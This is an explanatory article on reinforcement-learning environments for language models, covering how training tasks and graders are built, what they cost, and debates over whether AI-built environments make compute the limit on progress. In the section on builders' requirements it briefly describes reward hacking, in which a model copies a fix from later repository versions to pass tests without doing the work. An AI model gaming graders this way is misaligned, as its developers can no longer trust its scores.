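# If AI systems build their own reinforcement-learning environments, does compute replace human labor as the limit on progress?

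## What is an RL environment, and why has building one taken so much human work?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to answer questions, write software or do office work. Reinforcement learning (RL) has become a central part of this later training since 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained on math and coding problems with checkable answers. In RL, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

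So far, people have built most of the problems that models train on, increasingly with AI help. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over this work entirely, leaving computing power as the only limit on how fast models improve.

### One task, 64 attempts

Suppose a calendar program rejects 29 February, so one of the automated tests in its code repository (the project's files) fails. To train a model on this bug, a developer needs an RL environment, the setting in which the model acts. Here the environment consists of a container (a self-contained copy of an operating system, with the project and everything it depends on), the commands the model may run in it, and the files those commands change. The task is the particular problem. It has a prompt asking for the fix, a starting state (the repository before the fix), and a grader, here a script that runs the tests and returns 1 if they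 pass and 0 if not. A rollout is one complete attempt, in which the model might list the files, open the date module, edit a line, run the tests and stop.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes environments from tasks. An environment is a set of executable rules that define the possible states, the available actions, how actions change the state, what the model can observe, and what signals come back, such as test results. A task adds a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a way to verify success. For example, a second bug in the calendar program is a new task in the same environment. Taking away the model's command line and leaving it only a file editor creates a new environment, because this changes the rules of interaction.

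During training the model attempts the same task many times, say 64. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. A common algorithm for the next step is group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It gives each rollout an "advantage": the rollout's score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. The update then pushes up the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and pushes it down in rollouts with a negative one. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Token Hidden Reward*, give the closed form for pass/fail scores. If $q$ is the pass rate, the share of rollouts that the grader accepts, then

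$$\hat A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

The table below shows this calculation for 64 rollouts. The last column counts the possible success-failure pairs, a rough measure of how much contrast the group offers.

| Pass rate | Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Success–failure pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
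| 0% | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 2 | +5.57 | −0.18 | 124 |
| 70% | 45 | +0.65 | −1.54 | 855 |
| 100% | 64 | 0 | – | 0 |

At 0% and at 100%, every score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the 64 attempts use computing time without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups that contain both successes and failures. The number of fully solved prompts kept rising during that training, so a fixed stock of tasks becomes less useful as the model improves.

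The 3% row is less reliable than it looks. Dividing by the standard deviation scales every mixed group to the same overall size, however little contrast it contains, and here nearly all of that size comes from two attempts. If one of the two passed by a fluke, half of the upward push reinforces the fluke. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, a 2026 paper on training agents, accordingly puts the worst signal-to-noise ratio at pass rates near zero. A task with a true pass rate of 3% may also produce no successes at all, which happens about 14% of the time in a group of 64 rollouts and 78% of the time in a group of eight.

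Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* that four measures of the signal, including the pair count, are highest at a 50% pass rate. With 64 rollouts the maximum is 1,024 pairs, of which the 70% group keeps 83% and the 3% group 12%. They then applied this finding to repository-repair tasks much like the calendar bug. When most rollouts in a group failed, they restarted the model partway through one of its own successful attempts; when most succeeded, they restarted it partway through a failed one. This moved pass rates toward 50%, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached the best score of ordinary training in half the time. A 32-billion-parameter model reached roughly the same best score as ordinary training 1.55 times faster, but did not beat it. The scores average repeated evaluations of a model, not repeated training runs, so luck in training could explain some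 of the difference.

All of this assumes that the model learns only from the score. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that also uses error messages and other text from a failed attempt. The model is trained so that its predictions without that text match the ones it makes with it, which means it can still learn something from a group of attempts that all fail. It is less clear how much it can learn this way. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that existing methods of this type rely heavily on successful attempts and work less well when those are scarce.

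### What builders and buyers ask of a task

In early 2026, Chris Barber and JS Denain published an interview study of the RL environment industry through the research group Epoch AI. They interviewed 18 people, nine in calls and nine in writing, at startups that build environments, leading AI labs, and "neolabs", which are newer model developers such as Cursor. The sample is small and anonymous, and some interviewees sell environments, which gives them a reason to stress how hard good ones are to make. But researchers at companies that buy environments raised much the same points.

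An environment first had to be sound, meaning that a high score shows the model did the work. Models often find a way to earn the score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In the calendar repository, the model might look through later saved versions of the project, where a human has already fixed the bug, and copy the fix.

Interviewees also wanted tasks in the right range of difficulty. Several gave a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The arithmetic above explains part of this. The minimum also screens out tasks that are unsolvable because of a missing file or a wrong test, since one legitimate success shows that a task can be solved. At the other end, a task with a pass rate around 70% might be ready to discard. The signal is still strong there, so the reason is presumably that the pass rate is expected to reach 100% soon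 and harder tasks would make better use of the compute.

Some requirements apply to a collection of tasks and can't be checked on a single task. One neolab researcher asked for a "smooth gradient" of difficulty. One interviewee described a mix in which the model succeeds at some tasks 0% of the time, some 5% and some 30%, since it can start to solve the 0% tasks after some training. Tasks should also share skills, so that practice on one helps with the next.

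### The steps of construction

Building an environment starts with choosing what to teach the model. Mechanize, a company of about 35 people that builds software engineering tasks for AI labs, requires each task to expose a real gap in what the best current models can do. Its new employees' most common mistake is picking ideas that are far too easy. Avoiding this depends more on long experience with the models than on training in machine learning. Barber and Denain heard similar views. One founder told them that domain knowledge and prompting skill matter more for writing tasks than machine-learning skills do, and a neolab researcher thought a very heavy user of coding agents might judge the limits of current models better than an AI researcher.

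Building the setting is engineering work. For the calendar bug, someone has to recreate a machine that can run an old version of the project, with the right version of every library it needs. For office work, it usually means copying a product, such as Airbnb, Excel or the Bloomberg terminal, to use Barber and Denain's examples. One copied spreadsheet program can be used for hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has just one. A lab researcher complained that many website copies are buggy, hastily generated and useless for training.

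Then somebody writes the tasks and their graders. A job advertisement, Mindrift's *Software Engineering Evaluation Specialist* (2026), lists what a finished coding task includes:

- a realistic scenario, such as a real bug or a missing feature
- a container that anyone can rebuild exactly
- tests that check the outcome, not the particular commands, and do not give away the fix
- instructions in the style of a ticket that a developer would receive
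- a reference solution, which proves that the task is solvable

The author also tunes the difficulty until leading agents succeed 20–60% of the time. For those agents, that range is close to where the training signal peaks, but a weaker model in training will pass less often. Mindrift estimates about ten hours for an author's first task and five for each later one, and asks for three years of professional backend programming experience. At Mechanize, a task takes one engineer roughly a week, even though coding agents write most of the code. The company aims for tasks that combine several sources of difficulty, such as a subtle display bug that the model can track down only by questioning a simulated colleague.

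Building a grader takes both engineering and judgment. Mechanize combines ordinary tests with a language model that applies a written rubric. The tests are reliable but require a more detailed prompt, while the language model can handle open-ended work but may score the same work differently from run to run. The company describes one faulty grader that checked for a parameter name the model had no way of knowing. Another looked for the finished work on the main branch of the original repository, but the model had interpreted the instruction differently and pushed its work to its own copy. It scored zero regardless of the quality of its code. Engineers find and fix such faults by having agents attempt the task, reading the transcripts, deciding whether the model or the grader was at fault, and revising. This testing takes up more of their week than any other step.

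Outside software, building an environment depends more on domain knowledge. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts in fields such as investment banking and law built 33 simulated workplaces, with about 166 files each, and wrote 480 tasks in them. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), physicists turned their own research projects into tasks. The original projects had taken about 270 days on average, and the organizers accepted 56 of 182 submissions. The 130 web-search tasks in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) and their graders took at least 1,000 hours of work, or nearly eight hours per task. These are all benchmarks, which measure models instead of training them, and their makers may be more selective than a lab buying training environments. But benchmarks and training environments have the same parts, and labs can use one environment for either purpose.

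The remaining work is managing the builders. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are not that hard to find, and that the real difficulty is supervising them and controlling quality. A neolab researcher worried about contractors who hand in a language model's output as their own. The benchmark projects give an idea of the overhead. The *FrontierPhysics* team meets each new reviewer one-on-one, audits that person's first review and rejects submissions that look wholly AI-written. For *AgencyBench* (2026), 20 experts wrote 138 tasks, and four others all had to agree on each one. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses an AI reviewer before the human ones, but two people still go through each task.

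### Why pretraining text needed less work

In an August 2025 post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that pretraining needed internet text, the supervised training that followed needed conversations written by contract workers, and RL needs a large and varied set of environments. The internet text existed before anyone thought of training on it. The training data for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Automatic filters and software that removes duplicates then cut them down. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by deleting exact copies, and then to 39.1 billion by blocking spam and adult sites. People design the filters, but they don't have to write the documents for training. The documents also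 need no grader, because the training software checks the model's prediction against the next word on the page.

Text also yields more information per unit of work than RL does. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that in pretraining the model gets a token's worth of information from each prediction. In RL, a pass/fail score for a whole rollout carries at most one bit, by the entropy measure that Zhu and colleagues use, and only about 0.2 bits when the pass rate is 3%.

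GitHub, the site where programmers share code, holds a vast number of bugs together with their fixes, but turning these into RL environments takes human work. For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a script to extract 64,689 tasks from 358 repositories. Each task had a description of the problem, a snapshot of the code and a set of tests, but none had the software setup needed to run the tests. The team picked 11 repositories, configured the software by hand and checked that the human fix passed more tests than the original code. This took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 processor-core hours, and produced 2,438 usable tasks.

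That comes to five minutes of labor per task, against Mindrift's five hours. The figure is so low because programmers had already done the rest of the work when they reported, tested and fixed those bugs. Agents can now take over much of the installation too. For *BeyondSWE* (2026), an agent works through the setup errors until the old tests run. The pipeline then runs the relevant tests five times and discards any task on which they give inconsistent results. Banks and law firms have no comparable public record of problems with tests attached, so someone has to write the prompt, the files and the grader for their tasks from scratch.

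## What exactly does the forecast claim, and who holds it?

The forecast combines five claims, and most people in the debate defend or attack only some of them. Different evidence would count against each.

1. AI systems can build sound, useful environments. This is wrong if audits keep finding that many AI-built tasks are unsolvable, wrongly graded or easy to cheat, or if models that train on them get no better at anything else. The audited environments must be ones that no engineer has repaired, because otherwise their quality may be due to the engineer.
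2. Human labor then stops limiting the supply. This fails if the human hours behind each usable environment stop falling, for example because people spend the time they save on writing tasks on choosing and checking them.
3. Additional RL compute turns into capability at a steady rate. One way to make "steady" precise is that each doubling of RL compute adds about the same amount of skill on tasks outside the training set. Shrinking gains would refute this, provided the lab still had plenty of fresh environments.
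4. Better models build better environments. A lab could test this by keeping the construction method and the budget fixed, having a weaker and a stronger model each build a set of environments, and training identical copies of a third model on the two sets. If both copies improve equally, the claim is wrong.
5. This loop speeds up AI progress on fixed hardware. Labs keep buying chips, so nobody can observe this directly. The nearest substitute is the amount of compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If that amount falls no faster as AI systems take over more of the construction, the loop is not speeding anything up.

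Progress doesn't automatically accelerate when better models build better environments. If each round of this loop adds half as much as the one before, progress continues for a while and then fades.

### Cheaper labor, main limit, only limit

The claim about compute has three versions. The weakest is that building an environment takes fewer hours of human labor. A stronger version is that compute becomes the main limit, so a lab gains more from extra chips than from extra engineers. The strongest is that compute becomes the only limit, and extra human labor adds nothing.

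An invented lab shows why the difference matters. It employs 100 engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 200,000 hours in total. If a task takes $h$ hours of labor and the lab has enough RL compute to train on $K$ tasks a year, the number of tasks it can both build and use is

$$N = \min\left(\frac{200{,}000}{h},\ K\right).$$

| Human hours per task | Tasks the engineers can build | Tasks the compute can handle | What limits the lab |
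|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5,000 | 50,000 | labor |
| 20 | 10,000 | 50,000 | labor |
| 2 | 100,000 | 50,000 | compute |
| 2 | 100,000 | 150,000 | labor |
| 0 | no limit | 150,000 | compute |

A task at Mechanize takes about forty hours of human work. If a lab halved that time, it could produce twice as many tasks, but labor would still be the limit. At two hours per task, compute would become the limit, but if the lab then tripled its compute, it would run short of labor again. Labor would permanently stop being the limit only if tasks took no human time. Otherwise, with a constant workforce, hours per task would have to keep falling at least as fast as compute grew to prevent labor from becoming the limit again.

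The formula leaves out some ways around a shortage of tasks. A lab with spare compute can run more rollouts on each task, or generate many candidate tasks and throw most of them away. The formula also treats all tasks as interchangeable, but a lab might have more coding tasks than it can use and hardly any good ones in tax law. Compute could then be the main limit on progress in coding, and labor the main limit in tax law.

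### The optimists' order of events

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* uses it as the main example of the story told by optimists, meaning people who expect fast progress, though many of them are also among the most worried about it. In this story, AI systems first become good enough at coding and research to automate AI research. Within a few months, they generate synthetic data (training material written by AI) and learning environments for the next generation of systems, and they develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a human does. After that, they learn new fields mostly from synthetic data and need only a little human data or real-world use to confirm that the algorithm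 works.

In this story, AI systems automate research before they build their own environments, so self-built environments do not start the acceleration. The new learning algorithm also reduces the number of environments a model needs. The story could therefore hold even if returns to RL compute are poor under today's methods, but it depends on a breakthrough in learning that the five-part chain doesn't include.

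Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, laid out the argument of AI 2027 in a comment on *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 critique of the scenario by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on Interconnects. By his reading, AI systems that fully automate research engineering would make AI research about five times faster. Human researchers without AI help would need roughly five more years to go from there to systems that beat people at all of AI research, but the speedup would shorten that. The resulting AI researchers would make progress about 25 times faster. A fifth of the lab's compute would run 200,000 copies of them, each working at 40 times human speed. Greenblatt stressed that these systems would also take over the messy work on data. If so, they would remove the labor limit on environments along with every other labor limit in research. He thought the scenario was aggressive but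 plausible, and would have put the first speedup at three times rather than five.

According to Transformer, the same premise underlies Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier essay *Situational Awareness*: once AI systems can automate their own improvement, an intelligence explosion could follow in under a year. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organization Forethought, is also among the optimists Transformer describes. He expects AI systems to quickly find far more efficient ways to learn, since humans show that such learning is possible when, for example, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He thinks AI can learn mostly in digital environments, with a small sample of human-made tasks to check that its skills carry over. He told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way" to provide the money needed to overcome a shortage of data.

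Davidson's view is close to the middle version of the claim, in which compute is the main limit. He still wants some human-made tasks as a check, and the story built on AI 2027 also includes some for that purpose.

### Greenblatt on trends and thresholds

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), Greenblatt argued that better environments had already driven a substantial part of AI progress since late 2024. Anyone who extends that trend is therefore already counting on further improvements of this kind. He was responding to some people who had told him that AI companies had so far trained on poor environments, and that capabilities would soon jump once the companies got good ones.

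He made the same point about AI progress in general. A smooth trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks to insiders like a reason to expect a jump, and progress would slow down without new ones. He counted perhaps two advances in 20 years that had massively broken the trend: deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition model AlexNet, and "maybe" generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. He said RL and reasoning models had probably pushed 2025 somewhat above the trend, but not by that much.

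Greenblatt argued that even if companies had only just started to care about the quality of their environments, the extra effort would come out of other work that was nearly as useful, and that companies had been shifting effort in this way all along. He thought progress would rise above the trend only if good environments were a much better use of resources than the alternatives, and he saw little public evidence for that.

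He saw no reason to expect AI systems to suddenly become able to build high-quality environments for themselves, least of all within a year. Before AI systems can do most of this work alone, they can substantially help people build mediocre environments, so the benefit should arrive gradually. He assumed that some of it already had. At the time he thought AI systems would struggle to build good environments mostly on their own, and he guessed that this ability was about three years away.

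He granted that a self-building loop could make progress superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would rise. The mechanism would be the same as when AI systems automate AI research in general. But he didn't expect this to affect overall progress much, and he expected any effect to build up gradually. He had seen little sign of it over the previous year, though he admitted it was hard to tell. He also acknowledged that a breakthrough in building environments could prove him wrong.

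In the comments on the forum copy of *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), one reader doubted that a trend could already include everything when companies are short of people and of capacity to test ideas. The reader also suggested that Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds, might already make video-game environments with much less than an hour of a developer's time. Greenblatt replied that he was mostly thinking of software engineering, where he didn't think Genie mattered. Another reader pointed out that one trend Greenblatt often relied on, the evaluator METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, was noisy and covered only about two years.

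The argument from trends works better against a single jump than against a loop. If AI systems did a small part of the construction work in 2025 and do most of it later, the 2025 trend reflects little of the later effect. Gradual automation can also have sudden effects. Once AI does 90% of the labor, the same engineers can produce ten times as many environments, and at 99% they can produce ten times as many again. But the extra environments help only while there is compute to train on them. In the invented lab with compute for 50,000 tasks, cutting the labor from two hours to one would change nothing. So even abrupt automation could have the modest effect that Greenblatt predicted.

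### What has Greenblatt changed his mind about?

By August 2026, Greenblatt had a higher opinion of AI systems' ability to build RL environments. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called them "actually pretty good" at it, as long as they start with some idea of what to build. He said that companies were using huge amounts of AI labor for this. He thought environments had improved since 2024 mainly because of this labor and because developers had learned which environments they wanted and how to structure them, and much less because companies had hired more human experts.

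The condition in his statement matters because, if somebody still has to supply the idea, labor per environment has fallen, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

His view on acceleration seems to have changed less. His 2025 comment on AI 2027 already described a rapid software-only intelligence explosion as likely. In the 2026 interview, he expected AI systems to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. His median expectation is that once they match the top human experts, four or five years' worth of AI progress will happen in one year. Self-built environments are only part of the cause. One kind he described contains a training program with a subtle bug, and the grader checks whether the model finds it. He also suggested that when an AI researcher's real experiment turns out well, the lab could turn it into an environment and train the next model on it.

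### Can labs do without human experts?

Patel came to the interview thinking that both compute and human expert data would limit AI progress. He attributed much of the gain since GPT-3 to an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that turns expert judgment into training data and environments. He argued that it would have been very difficult to make the models of 2022 good at coding without human experts, and he expected the same difficulty in training models to run a chip factory or get a bill through Congress. As evidence of what expertise is worth, he cited a *Business Insider* report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize.

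Greenblatt replied that labs spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel compared data to oil, which is a small share of the economy even though the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt also argued that AI research would not be much worse off with a quarter as much expert data.

Patel and Greenblatt could both be right, because Patel's example concerns having no expert data, while Greenblatt's concerns having less of it. A bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise output most, so Greenblatt's argument bears directly on whether human labor is the bottleneck now. Patel's argument bears on whether labs could ever do without human labor, as the strongest version of the claim requires. After the interview, Patel wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speedup is plausible.

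*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary that sides mostly with Greenblatt, traces Patel's doubts to the assumption that AI learns to do a thing only from checkable examples of it. The commentary objects that nobody had examples of an AI doing what current AI can do. If the examples can come from simpler skills, it is unclear how simple those skills can be. The disagreement is about transfer, meaning how far skills learned in one setting carry over to others. Greenblatt expects a model that has practiced learning on the job in very many environments to pick up chip engineering at the factory, while Patel doubts that the skill would carry over that far.

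Some people who build environments agree with Patel. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies, including environments that train models to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). He told Transformer that this work depends on experts in attacking AI systems, and that there are only so many good ones to hire. He warned that companies that rush will "just produce slop". McIntyre sells this expertise, so he benefits from its scarcity, but he also said the situation could eventually change. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that money could fix the shortage quickly, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet.

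### Who decides what to train for?

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (September 2026) asked three researchers what technical reason would best explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open-source models, answered that AI might master everything people put into an environment but still fail outside it. He thought this unlikely, because skills from RL already generalize in practice. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed to models' weak judgment and limited ability to check their own work. A model can write far more code than a person, he said, without making that person 100 times more productive.

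Schulman also thinks that people will hold on longest to the job of deciding what they want from AI, according to 张's account of the conversation in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", where RSI is recursive self-improvement). He said that the teams that train models after pretraining are large because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. The same applies to environments, because a grader encodes what the developer wants. An AI system could write the code for every grader and still depend on people to say what counts as good work. Millidge raised the related problem that the loop can't run by itself without AI that can set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set the next goal over a long period without going off course.

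Schulman and Millidge still expect rapid AI progress overall. Both found it plausible that AI researchers will be ten times more productive within two years. Schulman expects AI to surpass top human experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three or four years. Millidge expects this in about five, with some neglected fields taking longer. The third guest, Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the AI company Baseten, expects both milestones to take five to ten years. He worries that progress will need another discovery as large as RL, and that models trained on environments like today's may be unable to make it. In that case, a lab's progress could level off even with unlimited environments.

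Lambert, whose critique of AI 2027 prompted Greenblatt's comment, doubts the acceleration for a different reason. He argued in Interconnects that progress depends on data research, which is too messy for a system that optimizes a narrow score. While working on Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, he and his colleagues found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved math and reasoning. He called this a lucky find that a search for higher scores would not lead to. He also thought progress was too closely tied to growing compute to sustain itself. In a later Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI systems are making AI research much easier and that self-improvement is real, but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

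## Is labor or compute the scarcer input today?

AI labs spend far more on compute than on the people who build environments. That alone doesn't show which of the two limits their progress, since labs might spend more on these people if they could find more of them to hire.

### What a task costs

In January 2026, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One founder called $20,000 "rare but possible", and especially complex software engineering tasks can cost that much.

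Building a replica of a product for the model to work in costs extra. A website replica costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and the research firm SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026). Vendors hire overseas developers to build the replicas, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. A faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. If each replica were used for 300 tasks, the Slack replica would add $1,000 to the cost of each task, and the website replica about $67.

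These prices are a poor measure of labor. Two founders independently said a lab pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of tasks as for tasks the vendor can also sell to others. Building a task takes the same work either way, so exclusivity alone could explain much of the tenfold spread in task prices. Labs also pay vendors for quality checks and for the ability to staff a project faster than the lab could.

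Hourly rates measure the cost of labor more directly. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Many of these experts work through Mercor, a company that finds professionals to write and grade training material. Mercor pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, so a lab might pay $600 for that hour. At that rate, the January range of $200 to $2,000 per task buys between 20 minutes and a little over three hours of an attorney's time. Mindrift expects even a practiced author to spend five hours on a coding task. Either legal tasks take less time to write than coding tasks, or those written at this rate cost more than $2,000.

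Some environments need a third input besides labor and compute, such as laboratory experiments. Kourabi and Patel note that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. If each of 64 rollouts ended in a $500 experiment, the experiments for one pass over the task would cost $32,000, and making the task cheaper to write would hardly matter.

### Spending on data and on compute

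In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Its actual spending may have been much lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was paying vendors of coding and computer-use environments tens of millions of dollars a year, and that this would probably grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic was paying $90 million, fivefold growth would bring the total to only $450 million. Wing VC has little reason to make the market look small, because it led a funding round for Bespoke Labs, which builds simulated companies for agents to work in (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

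Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion with OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development in 2026, which is about $19 billion, roughly double the 2025 figure. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in total in 2026, presumably including what it needs to serve its users.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, which brings the nine-month total to about $19 billion. If Anthropic had spent $1 billion on environments in that time, that would equal about 5% of its compute spending. Wing VC's figures imply less than 2%. Much of that compute serves customers, so both percentages would be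 somewhat higher if measured against training compute alone.

The gap may be widening. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026).

Environments are only part of what labs spend on data. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop foundation models. June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. Mercor also sells model evaluation and expert feedback, so most of this money may have nothing to do with environments. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge, a competitor, was taking in close to $1 billion a year by January 2026.

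According to Transformer, AI labs spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute. It adds that the gap is probably smaller if you include the staff time and compute that labs use to produce their own data. Some people guess that data generation uses around 20% of compute. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of compute spending, that would be about $8 billion a year, several times Mercor's revenue.

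If those guesses are roughly right, compute already accounts for much of the cost of producing training data. Similarly, the data supplier Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference (running finished models) as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. The salaries must be those of its own staff, because its outside experts receive about two-thirds of its revenue, and it could not spend twice its revenue on inference.

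### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, Mechanize, August 2025) argues that labs should pay much more for each task. The argument starts from the cost of training on one.

A rollout on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, took about 20,000 tokens on average. In Mechanize's experience, rollouts on the newest training tasks already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so the authors expected 500,000 tokens within a year. For the price of a token they used what customers paid for output from Grok 4, xAI's model at the time: $15 per million. A lab that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output at that price. With 64 rollouts per task, the number DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, one training run costs

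$$\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \$15 \times 64 = \$480 \text{ per task.}$$

Labs also use a task more than once, in research runs as well as in the final one. If they use it five times, the total is $2,400. With the 100,000-token rollouts of August 2025, five uses cost $480, which is consistent with the authors' advice that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient.

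They then argue that data and compute are complements, so more of one helps little without the other. A lab that pays $2,400 to train on a task saves little by buying a $100 task instead of a better one, and may waste the $2,400. They predicted that spending per task would rise in proportion to compute per task, reaching a few thousand dollars within about a year. They also expected labs to rely more on full-time experts and less on cheap automation and low-paid contractors. Mechanize sells expensive, carefully built tasks, so it benefits if labs accept this argument.

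Whether the advice is right depends on how quickly a lab notices a bad task. Suppose half of $100 tasks are faulty and teach the model nothing, compared with a tenth of $1,000 tasks. If the lab spends the full $2,400 on every task, each useful one costs $5,000 in total if it buys $100 tasks and about $3,800 if it buys $1,000 tasks. If the lab drops faulty tasks after the first $480 run, those totals fall to about $3,100 and $3,600. So the expensive tasks save money mainly when faults are hard to detect. A task that no model can solve quickly shows a 0% pass rate, but a grader that is easy to cheat may produce plausible scores.

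Complementarity implies that labs need good tasks to go with their compute, but not that they must pay people to make them. If AI systems could build an equally good task for $10, a lab with $2,400 of compute per task should pay the $10 rather than thousands for human labor. The case for spending thousands assumes that good tasks will keep taking many hours of expert time, which would be false if AI systems built their own environments as forecast.

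### How did the price forecast turn out?

Greenblatt agreed with the direction of the argument but thought the forecast overstated spending on the average environment by "maybe 10x or more". In comments on his own September 2025 post, he put the compute for training on a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's figures imply $7.50 per rollout. He gave two reasons for the difference. Companies also train on many smaller tasks that need fewer tokens, and customers can easily pay three times what a token costs the company. He also expected spending on environments to stay around a tenth of spending on RL compute, because companies can buy more chips much more easily than they can buy more good environments. He found it more plausible that labs would pay thousands of dollars for some high-quality environments than for the typical one.

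Barber and Denain's interviewees reported prices of $200 to $2,000 in January 2026, five months into the forecast period, which is the closest published check. The geometric mean of that range is about $630. If "a few thousand" means $3,000, Mechanize's figure was about five times too high at that point and Greenblatt's correction was about two times too low. The price could still rise in the seven months that remained.

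The evidence for the rest of the year is indirect. A Mechanize task takes one engineer about a week. At a price of $2,000, it would bring in only $50 per hour of work, so Mechanize's tasks probably sell for more than $2,000. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the labor alone would cost $4,000. This fits the forecast for the top of the market, as Greenblatt allowed, but it is weak evidence about the typical task.

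The prediction that labs would turn away from automation is harder to judge. By August 2026, Greenblatt was describing huge amounts of AI labor going into environments. But some of that labor also goes into expensive tasks, since coding agents write most of the code at Mechanize.

### What would almost free construction buy?

Mechanize's numbers can also test the forecast that AI systems will remove the labor limit. Let $B$ be the cost of building a task now, $b$ the cost after automation, and $C$ the cost of training on it. If a lab can move money freely between building and training, the same budget pays for

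$$\frac{B + C}{b + C}$$

times as many trained tasks as before.

Suppose a task costs $1,000 to build and $2,400 to train on. A budget of $34 million then covers 10,000 tasks. If AI systems build the same task for $10, the budget covers about 14,100 tasks, or 1.4 times as many. Building costs fall by 99%, but the increase is limited because most of the money was already going to compute. The budget would cover only 1.08 times as many tasks if each had originally cost $200 to build, and 1.8 times as many if each had cost $2,000.

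The result depends heavily on the $2,400 figure. The table repeats the calculation with $480, the cost of a single run with Mechanize's long rollouts, and with $100, which is about the cost of a single run with 100,000-token rollouts and is well within Greenblatt's range.

| Cost to build a task before automation | Gain if training costs $100 | Gain if training costs $480 | Gain if training costs $2,400 |
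|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.7× | 1.4× | 1.08× |
| $1,000 | 10× | 3.0× | 1.4× |
| $2,000 | 19× | 5.1× | 1.8× |

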